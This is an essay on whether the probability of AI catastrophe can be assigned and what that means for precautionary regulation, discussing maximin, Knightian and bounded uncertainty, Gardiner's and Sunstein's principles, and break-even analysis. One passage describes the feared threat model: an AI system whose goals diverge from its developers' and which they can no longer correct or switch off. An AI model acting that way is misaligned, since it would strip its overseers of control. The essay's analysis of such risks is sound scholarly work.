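# Whether the probability of AI catastrophe is too uncertain to assign, and what follows for precaution

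## What narrowed precaution requires, and what "unassignable" can mean

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with activities that might do serious harm but haven't been shown to. A forerunner shaped German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions now appear in treaties and statutes around the world. Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Much of the debate over the principle has concerned nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. It now extends to artificial intelligence because some researchers believe future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

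Some versions of the precautionary principle apply only when nobody can assign a probability to the harm. AI catastrophe may meet this condition, because no record of past cases shows how likely it is and informed people give very different probabilities. Whether it does depends partly on facts about AI and forecasting, and partly on what "nobody can assign a probability" means.

### From strong to narrowed precaution

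The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever an activity carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this forbids every option, including inaction. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal. Longer drug trials protect some patients from harmful medicines, but others die waiting for effective ones. A strict limit on arsenic can put a small water company out of business and lead its customers to dig wells with more arsenic than the company's water had. Some researchers also argue that heavy regulatory spending shortens lives by making people poorer. On their disputed figures, a rule costing $200 million could, at worst, cause about thirty deaths.

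The precautionary principle can still contradict itself even if it requires a minimum of evidence before it applies. The philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the side effects of a precaution may pass the same evidential test as the original danger, in which case the principle both recommends and condemns the precaution. A weaker rule, which states only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, avoids the contradiction, but critics reply that hardly any reasonable person ever thought otherwise.

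A narrowed principle tries to avoid both failures by applying to fewer cases. It has three parts. A harm condition states how bad the threatened outcome must be, usually catastrophic or irreversible. An uncertainty condition states how little anyone must know about the probabilities. A prescribed response states what to do, which can be anything from more research to an outright ban. Steel describes much the same structure as a "tripod" and treats each part as adjustable. "Ban the activity if irreversible harm is possible" and "substitute a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm" are both versions of the principle, but they would require very different actions from a regulator.

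The uncertainty condition usually requires that the threat be credible and that its probability be poorly known. Any imagined catastrophe could trigger the rule if credibility weren't required, and there would be no reason to depart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis if the probabilities were well known. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner and Sunstein himself have each proposed a principle that includes the second requirement. The two requirements conflict somewhat, because whatever makes a threat credible is also evidence about how likely it is.

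Narrowing the principle only partly answers the old objection. Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if that same version does not also count against it. Suppose someone argues that halting AI development would leave humanity without its best defence against an engineered plague, and that nobody can assign a probability to that outcome either. If the claim is credible, the narrowed principle again counts both for and against the halt. A defender of the halt then has to show that its worst case is less bad than that of continuing, or too far-fetched to count.

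### Risk, uncertainty and the worst case

The vocabulary of the uncertainty condition comes from economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, similarly distinguished roulette from matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. About such matters, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever", although people must act as if there were.

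In current usage, a decision involves *risk* when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It involves *Knightian uncertainty* when the decision-maker can name the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Much real uncertainty lies between the two. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses *bounded uncertainty* for cases in which we know, for example, that a probability is between 10% and 20% but know nothing about where in that range it lies. How close such a case is to risk depends on the width of the range. A range from 1.99% to 2% is risk for all practical purposes, while one from 1% to 99% leaves us close to knowing nothing.

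*Deep uncertainty* is a broader term that also covers disagreement. It applies when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells Hansson's example of such disagreement. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities could add iron acetate to it, though this would do some harm to the animals that drink there. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will be saved by the treatment, recover without it, or die either way. Each opinion includes a definite prediction, but the authorities have no agreed way to tell which one to believe.

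How should anyone choose without probabilities? One answer is *maximin*, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The encyclopedia illustrates it with two options and two possible states of the world, where higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects A because A's worst payoff is 6 and B's is 5. The rule ignores B's possible payoff of 15. If we knew that Scenario 1 had a probability of 99%, that choice would be absurd, because the probability-weighted average payoff would be 6.99 for A and 14.9 for B. We could choose B knowing much less than that, since a rough bound on the probability can be enough when the payoffs are lopsided. A has the higher average only if Scenario 2 has a probability above eight-ninths, about 89%, so anyone who could say only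 that it was "probably under 80%" would know enough to choose B.

Even when no probabilities can be assigned, how sensible maximin looks also depends on the payoffs. Sunstein compares an option with a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5 to another with a best case of 15 and a worst case of −6. Under maximin, one chooses the first because its worst case is less bad. That seems a mistake if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor annoyance, but much more reasonable if it is the difference between living and dying. He also imagines a society facing ten or twenty potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. Each is very expensive to remove. If the society followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*,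 calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under a few special conditions. Narrowed precaution is an attempt to state such conditions.

### Three readings of the condition

"The probability cannot be assigned" can mean that no probability exists, that none is reliable enough to act on, or that people don't agree on one. An ordinary purchase is enough to show how these meanings differ.

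A couple want to buy an old house with a long crack in the back wall, and they ask a surveyor how likely the wall is to fail within ten years. The construction is unusual, so nobody has a count of similar walls to consult. When pressed, the surveyor says one in ten. That is a probability at least in the sense of a *subjective probability*, a person's degree of belief expressed as a figure, and the couple accept it. But the surveyor has never seen a wall built this way and could as easily have said one in four, so the number may be worthless even though everyone agrees on it.

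Now suppose the couple hire two structural engineers, both with long records of sound judgement about odd old walls. One says 5% and the other 15%. These figures deserve much more trust than the surveyor's, but the couple no longer have a single agreed figure. They may not need one, because if the repair is cheap, either figure could justify paying for it.

The strongest claim is that *no probability exists*, and whether it is ever true depends on what a probability is. It is true of the wall if a probability has to come from counted cases, but if a degree of belief is enough, the wall had a probability as soon as the surveyor formed an opinion. The statistician L. J. Savage and the economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as though they had a probability of this second kind for every conceivable event.

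People often cite Knight in support of the claim, but his text supports it less than they might hope. Knight thought that a person facing an unmeasurable uncertainty still expresses the estimate as a fraction, successes out of trials, and feels the same way about it as about any other probability. For a decision taken on its own, he wrote, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. It matters when someone can group many cases together, as an insurer does. Human extinction is about as isolated as a case could be, so it is hard to base a special rule for it on Knight's authority.

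People who claim that *no reliable probability exists* accept that someone can state a number but question its use. Jon Elster, a social theorist whom Sunstein quotes, observed that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and then asked whether anyone would contemplate acting on it. Probably nobody would. But Norway is an easy case. Reliability is a matter of degree, and how much is needed depends on the decision. A rough guess about the chance of a fire is too unreliable for pricing an insurance policy but good enough for deciding to buy an extinguisher. Anyone who relies on this reading therefore needs to explain how reliable a probability must be for the decision at issue.

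That *no agreed probability exists* is the easiest of the three claims to establish, because it is about people and we can ask them. Taken alone, it is also the weakest reason to set probabilities aside. People can disagree because the problem is hard, but also because one party is ignorant or has an interest in the outcome. If disagreement were enough to trigger a precautionary rule, anyone could trigger it by publishing a dissenting number. Agreement is a poor guide too, as the surveyor's one in ten shows.

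If no probability exists, then no reliable or agreed one exists either. But disagreement does not prove that a probability is unreliable, and neither disagreement nor unreliability proves that none exists. A survey in which experts give answers from near zero to near certainty therefore shows only that they disagree. It may raise doubts about reliability, because the answers cannot all be close to the truth, but it does not show that no probability exists, and the respondents themselves gave several hundred. Judging reliability would require other evidence, such as the forecasters' records on comparable questions, if there are any.

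### What hangs on the answer for AI

If AI catastrophe meets the uncertainty condition, and the rest of the principle is satisfied, the decision may be based on the worst case. A government considering whether to restrict some kind of AI development would ask whether the disaster is credible, how bad it would be, and what the restriction would sacrifice or endanger. It would not have to settle whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 10%. If the uncertainty condition is not met, the government has to weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, however roughly, and the difference between 0.1% and 10% may determine its decision.

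Even when a risk fails the condition, ordinary weighing can recommend very strong measures if enough is at stake. A 1% chance of an event that kills eight billion people means eighty million expected deaths, and few existing safety programmes are scaled to a risk that large. The narrowed principle offers a way to justify precaution without first defending the 1%.

Some people who find AI's effects uncertain do not conclude that governments should be more cautious. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns what the new systems do. She favours rules for specific uses over general ones. This position is reasonable for faulty medical advice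 or a bad hiring tool, because people can notice the damage and change the rule. It is much harder to apply to a catastrophe that nobody would survive to learn from.

For that reason, it matters which catastrophe is under discussion. "AI catastrophe" can mean the extinction of humanity, the death of a large fraction of it, a permanent loss of human control, or a disaster on the scale of a bad pandemic. Extinction cannot be more probable than a category that includes it, so a person who gives 2% for extinction and another who gives 10% for "catastrophe" may not disagree. The time period matters in the same way, because one person may be estimating the chance by 2030 and another the chance by 2100.

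The state of knowledge may also differ. Pandemics and large cyberattacks have happened, so an analyst estimating the chance that AI will make one worse has some history to start from, even if it fits loosely. Human extinction has no precedent, so one could coherently hold that a usable range of probabilities exists for the smaller disasters but not for extinction. A narrowed principle would then apply to extinction and ordinary weighing to the rest.

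## Gardiner's principle: no reliable information about the probabilities

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it, and he argued that they should choose with the worst place in mind. He offered maximin only as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, though economists, among them John Harsanyi, attacked it as a general rule of choice. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought the rule applied.

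Rawls describes three conditions that favor maximin. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is at least extremely unsure of them. He "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain" above the minimum that maximin secures. The options he would reject have outcomes he could hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. Sunstein likens this situation to a "negative freeroll", a gamble in which the player can lose but cannot win anything that matters.

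Stephen Gardiner extended the conditions from justice to regulation in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Under his "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle", decision-makers should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. In his example, option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors B because being shot is far worse than a slap.

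The example meets Rawls's other conditions too. At worst, someone who chooses B forgoes $100 and gets slapped, which most people can put up with, and hardly anyone would accept being shot. But the choice also depends on not knowing the probabilities. Sunstein supposes that A brings the $100 with a probability of 99.99999% and that B brings the slap with the same probability. A might then be better. If someone values not being shot at $10 million, a one-in-ten-million chance of being shot costs $1 on average, and a near-certain $100 is easily worth that. But on the same valuation, A becomes the worse option once the chance of being shot exceeds about one in 100,000, even if B is certain to end in a slap. So someone can justify choosing B without knowing the probability, as long as they have no good grounds for thinking it is below that threshold.

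### How little one has to know

Gardiner's uncertainty condition holds when decision-makers "either lack, or have reason to sharply discount, information about the probabilities". Because a reason to discount sharply is enough, the condition is much easier to satisfy than Knightian uncertainty. The surveyor who gives an unfamiliar wall a one-in-ten chance of failing has supplied a probability, but the couple have reason to discount it sharply. Gardiner can therefore accept that people hold subjective probabilities about catastrophes, as long as he shows that those probabilities are a poor basis for action.

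Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that only this weaker requirement makes sense. If nobody could attach any probability to a disaster, nobody could say that it was a real danger either, because any evidence that it is one also supports some probability, however coarse. Hopster's examples come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, ties certain phrases to ranges of probability, so that "very likely" means 90–100%. It rates its confidence in each finding on a separate scale. In Hopster's hypothetical example, scientists put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1% and 18%, but have little confidence in that range. Gardiner's condition could still hold even though they had stated probabilities.

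Gardiner does not say how sharply information about the probabilities must be discounted. A person can put no trust in an estimate of 5% and still be sure that the chance is above one in a million. If extinction is at stake, that may be enough to justify the precaution by ordinary weighing of expected costs and benefits, without maximin.

The philosopher Greg Bognar makes a related complaint, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He concludes that if we treat all outcomes as equally likely when we lack information about them, and then choose the option with the highest expected value, we would get Gardiner's answers wherever his principle applies, and answers in many other cases as well. In the choice between A and B, a 50% chance of being shot does settle the matter. But ignorance gives us no more reason to assume 50% than 5%, so this method reaches the right choice from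 an arbitrary number.

### Climate change and modified crops

Gardiner thought that climate change satisfied his conditions. The climate system is so complex that the size, distribution and timing of the damage are uncertain, and the damage may be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would be expensive, but the cost seemed manageable for the world economy. Sunstein disputes this last point. He argues that if nations followed maximin, they would spend a great deal at once, and higher energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty, which nobody could be indifferent to. They disagree partly because Gardiner is considering the cost of stabilising emissions, while Sunstein is considering the cost of trying to remove the worst case altogether.

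The gains are harder to dismiss in Gardiner's other example, genetically modified crops. Supporters hoped that the crops would give humanity a secure supply of food. Gardiner answered that opponents who doubt this, or who think other methods could achieve it, are in effect arguing that the gains matter little. *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (Clarke, 2009) calls that reading highly implausible. Clarke thinks opponents go to such lengths to argue about food security because they care about it a great deal.

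Gardiner's answer is better than Clarke allows if other methods would work as well as the crops, because the crops would then add little to what people could have without them. The answer is much weaker if it relies on the claim that the crops will probably fail to produce the promised gains. That claim is a judgement of probability, and a principle meant for cases without reliable probabilities shouldn't need one to show that the gains don't count.

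Eighteen years after Gardiner's paper, Sunstein wrote that its example of genetically modified crops looked "badly out of date". He said the same of nuclear power. Jon Elster had applied similar reasoning to it, and had dismissed sun, wind and water as no more than "interesting side options". Sunstein's remark is weak evidence that the crops are safe, since he makes it in passing and cites no studies of them. But it illustrates that the principle applies to what is known at a given time. A precaution that was reasonable on the evidence of 2006 could be unreasonable on the evidence of 2024, and unless someone reviews it, people will keep bearing its burdens after the reason for it has gone.

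Gardiner also claimed that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases of precaution. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single rule could do this. She describes several precautionary practices from navigation, each suited to a different stage between meeting a problem and resolving it, and argues that no scale ranks them from weak to strong. This weakens Gardiner's claim to have found a core, but his principle could still give good advice in the cases that meet its conditions. Her point matters more for what we count as a precaution. Keeping watch, slowing down and leaving a way back are all precautions, and we can have good reason to take them before we know enough to compare worst cases.

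### Which threats are realistic

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be "realistic" in some appropriate sense, so that only credible threats count. As Clarke notes, Gardiner admits he has made little progress on how to tell which outcomes are realistic.

The addition seems to conflict with the uncertainty condition, but a threat can satisfy both. Sunstein points out in a footnote that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can assign some probabilities. By Hopster's argument, the same is true of anyone who accepts an outcome as a real possibility, since that person has judged its probability to be more than negligible. These judgments would violate the uncertainty condition if it required total ignorance, but it requires only a lack of reliable information. We can be confident that a probability is above some tiny threshold without having any idea how far above.

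Can we judge even that much without using a number? David Resnik, whose version of the principle the encyclopedia describes, thinks that scientific arguments can make a threat plausible, for example by showing that it has precedents or fits with what we already know. He is prepared to call a threat plausible while thinking it all but impossible that it will ever happen. Hopster suggests similar tests for climate risks:

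- whether scientists understand the mechanism
- whether independent lines of evidence support the outcome
- how far good experts agree
- whether the system is likely to produce surprises
- whether anything comparable has happened before

The fear that 5G networks will ruin people's health has no credible scientific basis, and we can see that without calculating the probability of harm. Hopster accepts that someone could in principle restate all this evidence as probabilities, but those probabilities might be too imprecise to help anyone decide.

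Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, consider a case where the probability estimate is itself in doubt. A substance is estimated to have a one in a billion chance of causing cancer, but the estimate has only a 1% probability of being correct. They argue that it would be ridiculous to ignore the substance, because the actual chance could be much higher. Yet multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, which makes the substance look safer because the estimate is doubtful. Setting a separate threshold for each figure is no better, because a tiny change in one could reverse the verdict even if the other had become far more reassuring. Hopster replies that multiplying is correct as long as we hold the worst case fixed, since less reliable evidence for a disaster makes that disaster less credible.

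They have different kinds of evidence in mind. Carter and Peterson's estimate is evidence of safety, so doubting it should worry us more. Hopster is discussing evidence of danger, and doubting that should worry us less. In both cases the multiplication leaves out the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong. Suppose that for the substance this chance is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then

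0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00099,

or about one in 1,000, and the original estimate hardly affects it. With an unprecedented danger, we may have no good figure for that second term. It is therefore hard to dismiss such a danger on the strength of one reassuring argument.

In a later reply to a critic, Carter and Peterson compare a reactor whose meltdown would kill ten people with one whose meltdown would kill ten billion. Weaker evidence would surely justify precautions against the larger disaster. But a standard that varies with the harm requires some agreement on how bad the harm is, and a regulator and a construction company may rate the loss of a salmon species very differently. Human extinction largely avoids this problem, because nearly everyone considers it catastrophic. Hopster would still apply the minimum threshold first and relax the standard only for threats that pass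 it, so that the size of an imagined disaster can't make up for a complete lack of evidence.

### The conditions applied to AI

Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but it is harder to show that extinction caused by AI is a realistic threat. Researchers who fear it describe a mechanism in which developers build a system more capable than they are, its goals turn out to differ from the ones they intended, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Investigators can look for parts of this mechanism in existing systems, unlike with the fear about 5G. The threat does less well on Hopster's other tests, since human extinction has no precedent and the experts disagree, but it probably still meets a threshold meant to exclude fantasies. A critic who wants to exclude AI catastrophe as well would have to be very sure that a particular step in the mechanism could not happen.

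Under Gardiner's wording of the uncertainty condition, people who favour precaution need only show that we have reason to sharply discount the existing estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They don't have to prove that nobody can estimate it. One such reason may be that informed people's estimates vary widely. The discount has to apply to low estimates as well as high ones, so a government that rejects an estimate of 10% because forecasters have no relevant record can't then rely on someone else's estimate of one in a million.

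Clarke considers Gardiner's condition that decision-makers care little for the gains to be the most limiting one, and AI fits it especially badly. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone with an incurable disease, for example, would probably care about a technology that might cure it.

One way to rescue the condition is to adopt Jonathan Aldred's reading, reported in the encyclopedia, that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. The condition could then hold however large the gains were. Many people would say that no gain can outweigh extinction, but this view commits them to giving up any benefit to remove even a slight credible chance of it. AI is only one possible source of such a chance, so Sunstein's example of a society that spends everything on its first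 potential catastrophe applies here too.

A more promising argument is that a precaution may only postpone the gains. If a two-year pause were enough to make AI safe, people would lose two years of benefits and keep the rest. That is a much smaller loss than giving up the gains altogether, though still a serious one for people who would have been cured during the pause.

The condition also assumes that the precaution secures an acceptable minimum. Option B does, because its worst outcome is a slap. A halt to AI development in one country secures much less if developers elsewhere carry on, and even a worldwide halt would leave other dangers in place.

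Smaller precautions fit the condition better. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, or to let outsiders test their systems, would cost little compared with what people hope to gain from AI. But in such cases the principle may be trivial. Sunstein observes that if $1 would remove a potentially catastrophic risk of unknown probability, people might as well pay it, and they hardly need a philosophical principle to reach that conclusion. Real disputes are usually about expensive precautions, where people do care about what they would lose.

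The charge is unfair because not everyone already takes inexpensive precautions. The encyclopedia cites many historical cases in which people argued against regulating an activity because nobody had conclusively proved it harmful, even though there was some evidence that it was. An AI company that refused an inexpensive safety test until someone proved its system dangerous would be making the same argument, and Gardiner's principle gives a government a reason to reject it. But some people want a halt, which goes much further than a safety test. Sunstein concludes that supporting a very costly halt would mean abandoning the requirement that decision-makers care little for the gains. One would then need another reason for basing the decision on the worst case.

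## Sunstein's principle: pure and bounded uncertainty, with AI as an example

Sunstein criticized the strong precautionary principle in 2003 and later proposed several replacements. Some apply only when nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe, while others rest on reasons for precaution that would hold even if we knew the probability.

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". He wrote that regulators facing such a risk might do best to follow maximin. Read literally, this uncertainty condition is stricter than Gardiner's. A regulator with a 5% estimate and good reason to distrust it would meet Gardiner's condition but might not meet Sunstein's.

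Sunstein next gave a broader version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which held that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible, for three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians may delay without justification because they bear the burden of a precaution now, while its benefits arrive in the distant future. The third reason is the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

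Only that last ground depends on missing probabilities. The first almost requires having them, since we can't say people underrate an expected loss without some idea of how likely the loss is. Political delay is a problem whether or not anyone knows the odds. Someone who thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was exactly 5% could therefore appeal to both grounds. Both justify correcting a bias so that governments take the precautions that careful weighing would recommend, but neither justifies ignoring the probabilities and looking only at the worst case.

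In the same year Sunstein proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle in an article for the *Cornell Law Review*. Under this principle, when a harm can't be undone and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. A government might, for example, pay for the means to stop the training of a dangerous AI system without yet using them. The option is valuable because the government expects to learn more before it has to decide. It can be valuable even if the government has already assigned the harm a probability, as long as new evidence could change that probability.

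The 2024 article on Knightian uncertainty returns to the stricter condition and applies it to AI. In 2005 Sunstein wrote that if aggressive measures against global warming are justified, one reason is that its risks are potentially catastrophic and science can't assign probabilities to the worst cases. The later article has nearly the same sentence, with AI in place of global warming. Both sentences begin with "if", so neither states that aggressive measures are justified.

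The change of example also shows how a hazard can move from one category to another. In 2005, climate change was Sunstein's leading example of a hazard whose probabilities could not be assigned. By 2024, he thought regulators might be able to say that the probability of a catastrophic outcome from climate change was above 2% and below 30%. He offers those figures only as an illustration, but if they are even roughly right, climate change no longer belongs in that category. Regulators could eventually become able to put similar bounds on the probability of AI catastrophe.

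### Narrow bands and wide ones

Sunstein contrasts bounded uncertainty with "pure" Knightian uncertainty, in which nothing limits the probability. In a bounded case, a hazard might threaten 10 million people, each with a chance of harm between one in 40,000 and one in 20,000. The regulator should then expect between 250 and 500 people to be harmed. That range is wide, but a health department could plan around it. As an example of pure uncertainty, Sunstein asks how likely it is that at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. He thinks the probability is above 0% and below 100%, and says there is little more to say.

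The difference matters because one standard objection to maximin applies only to cases of bounded uncertainty. The economist Richard Musgrave argued that people would choose by maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Suppose option A brings great wealth and welfare, except for a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. Option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing B, which seems crazy.

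Sunstein replies that the objection assumes we know the probabilities, so it does not apply under pure uncertainty. He concedes that it may apply when the probability is known to lie within a range. If regulators know only that the chance of a truly terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require them to eliminate the risk, even though every probability in that range is small. So people who want to apply maximin to AI need to show both that there is no single agreed probability of catastrophe and that nobody can set a low upper bound on it.

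### Break-even analysis

For bounded cases, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how large a measure's benefits would have to be to cover its costs. In his example, a regulation on something like cybersecurity costs $100 million. Its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, but analysts can't say how likely any value in that range is. The benefits exceed the cost by at least $50 million and perhaps by as much as $4.9 billion, so the regulator should go ahead without waiting for probabilities.

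The method can also count against a precaution. Sunstein imagines a new technology, which could be a particular use of AI, that costs society $500 million and has benefits between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would give up at least $100 million in net benefits, so he thinks it would be a bad idea.

Both examples are easy because the whole range lies above the cost. Suppose instead that the cybersecurity regulation cost $400 million. It would lose $250 million if the benefits were at the bottom of the range and gain $4.6 billion if they were at the top. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that only those two outcomes are possible, and call the probability of the better one *p*. The regulation breaks even when

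150 + 4,850*p* = 400,

which gives a *p* of about 5.2%. The regulator still doesn't need to know the probability, only whether it is above or below 5.2%.

Where a precaution would certainly prevent a single catastrophe, the calculation is simpler still. The break-even probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the loss is $5 billion, a precaution that costs $25 million is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 0.5%, and one that costs $150 million is worth taking when it is above 3%. Sunstein mentions several bands of probability in the course of his article, and they give different answers for these two precautions:

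| What we know about the probability | Spend $25 million? | Spend $150 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.02% and 0.05% | No | No |
| Between 1% and 5% | Yes | Undecided |
| Between 2% and 30% | Yes | Undecided |
| Between 10% and 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Between 1% and 99% | Yes | Undecided |

Sunstein describes the last band as close to pure Knightian uncertainty, which is a fair description of what we know. Yet we can decide whether to take the cheaper precaution as firmly with that band as with the band from 10% to 20%. With the much narrower band from 1% to 5%, we can't decide whether to take the more expensive precaution. To tell whether we know enough to act, we have to check whether the break-even probability falls inside the band, because the band's width alone isn't enough.

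Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis sometimes fails to give an answer. He imagines a technology whose costs could range from nothing to $900 billion, or far more if it wiped out humanity, and whose benefits could range from nothing to $900 billion or perhaps $2 trillion. If nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, the regulator has no probability to compare with the break-even threshold. The threshold isn't fixed either, because nobody knows how much a ban would save or sacrifice. Advanced AI, as its hopeful and fearful observers describe it, would fit this example, though Sunstein doesn't name the technology.

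### Two claims about AI

Sunstein considers the probability that AI will do horrific harm within the next fifty years and asks, "Is the right number 10%? 20%? 40%? 60%?" Frequentists, who base probabilities on how often similar things have happened, can't answer. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief to revise in the light of evidence. Sunstein asks on what basis they might answer, and adds that the question is rhetorical.

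Soon afterwards he grants that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare". He suggests that regulators typically face, at worst, a range of probabilities they can manage, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 5%.

The two claims are consistent if AI is one of the rare cases. Sunstein says that such cases arise and that we are living with some of them, though he doesn't say which. We also can't infer much about AI in particular from the rarity of pure uncertainty. He points out that regulators often deal with food safety, accidents at work and air pollution, where the same kind of harm recurs and can be counted. An AI catastrophe would not be a recurring harm of this kind. It also has the features that Sunstein lists as sources of uncertainty. It would be unprecedented, and it would depend on many factors that are hard to identify in advance and on how the parts of a complicated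 system affect one another.

One of Sunstein's remedies is harder to reconcile with his doubts about AI. He suggests that regulators who can't assign a probability may be able to assign probabilities to probabilities. A regulator who thinks 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right can average them and use 3%. But if she has no basis for choosing between 10% and 60%, she has no basis for saying how likely each is to be right. Anyone who answers his rhetorical question as he expects therefore has to give up this remedy for AI as well.

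Still, his question doesn't rule out bounded uncertainty, which requires a basis for a range of probabilities, not for a single number. All four of his figures are 10% or more. Someone could have no idea which of them is right and still have good grounds for rejecting both one in a million and 99.9%.

The range could come from one of three shortcuts that Keynes said people use when they know very little about the future. The first is to assume that the future will resemble the past. Sunstein applies it to AI, where it suggests that AI won't do horrific harm because earlier inventions haven't. The second is to trust that market prices already reflect the danger, and the third is to go along with what most other people believe. Keynes thought all three were liable to collapse, and Sunstein shares his doubts. The first is especially weak here because the people who fear AI say that, unlike earlier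 inventions, it can act against human wishes.

Another problem with the third shortcut is that the crowd doesn't agree. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* collects some of the best-known opinions. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate was a 5% chance that artificial superintelligence, if achieved, will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% if governments don't regulate AI strongly. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger is smaller than that from an asteroid.

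Bounded uncertainty means knowing that the probability lies within certain limits. The gap between LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates doesn't give us that knowledge, because it is only a range of opinions, and they are estimating different events over different periods.

A sounder way to set bounds on the probability is to look at particular routes to disaster. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two longtime critics of apocalyptic claims in environmental politics, takes this approach. They distrust precise-looking probabilities of AI catastrophe and want to examine the pathways and assumptions behind them. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but in their experience new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. If they are right, that resemblance helps to set the bounds.

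This works better for cyberattacks and pandemics, which Sunstein's "horrific harm" presumably includes, than for extinction, which has no precedent. Suppose someone is confident only that the probability of extinction is above one in a million and below 50%. That is bounded uncertainty by Sunstein's definition, but the top of the range is 500,000 times the bottom. Knowing the range would be enough to justify a very cheap precaution, but it would be almost no help in deciding whether to take an expensive one.

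AI extinction is therefore a case of bounded uncertainty for some decisions and, for practical purposes, of pure uncertainty for others. Sunstein places hazards on the continuum between the two according to what we know about them, but whether we know enough also depends on which response we are considering.

### Using maximin without probabilities

When the bounds don't settle a decision, Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit test of whether to follow maximin. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by following maximin. He argues that we can often answer both questions without any confidence about the probabilities. We do need to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, since a ranking from best to worst isn't enough.

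Suppose that allowing a new technology, rather than banning it, could bring net benefits of as much as $2 billion a year or could leave society $10 million worse off. Maximin recommends the ban, because losing $10 million is worse than no change. Sunstein would reject that advice if losing $10 million were "not a big deal". He might then even favour *maximax*, the rule that picks the option with the best possible outcome.

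This is sensible, but it relies on an implicit probability judgment. If $2 billion and −$10 million are the only possible outcomes, the ban is better on average only when the loss has a probability above about 99.5%. We feel safe in rejecting the ban because we are sure the probability isn't that high. The rough test is a break-even analysis with a threshold so extreme that people leave it unstated. Sunstein makes a similar complaint about Elster's dismissal of sun, wind and water as sources of energy, asking, "With what implicit probability judgment was that sentence written?"

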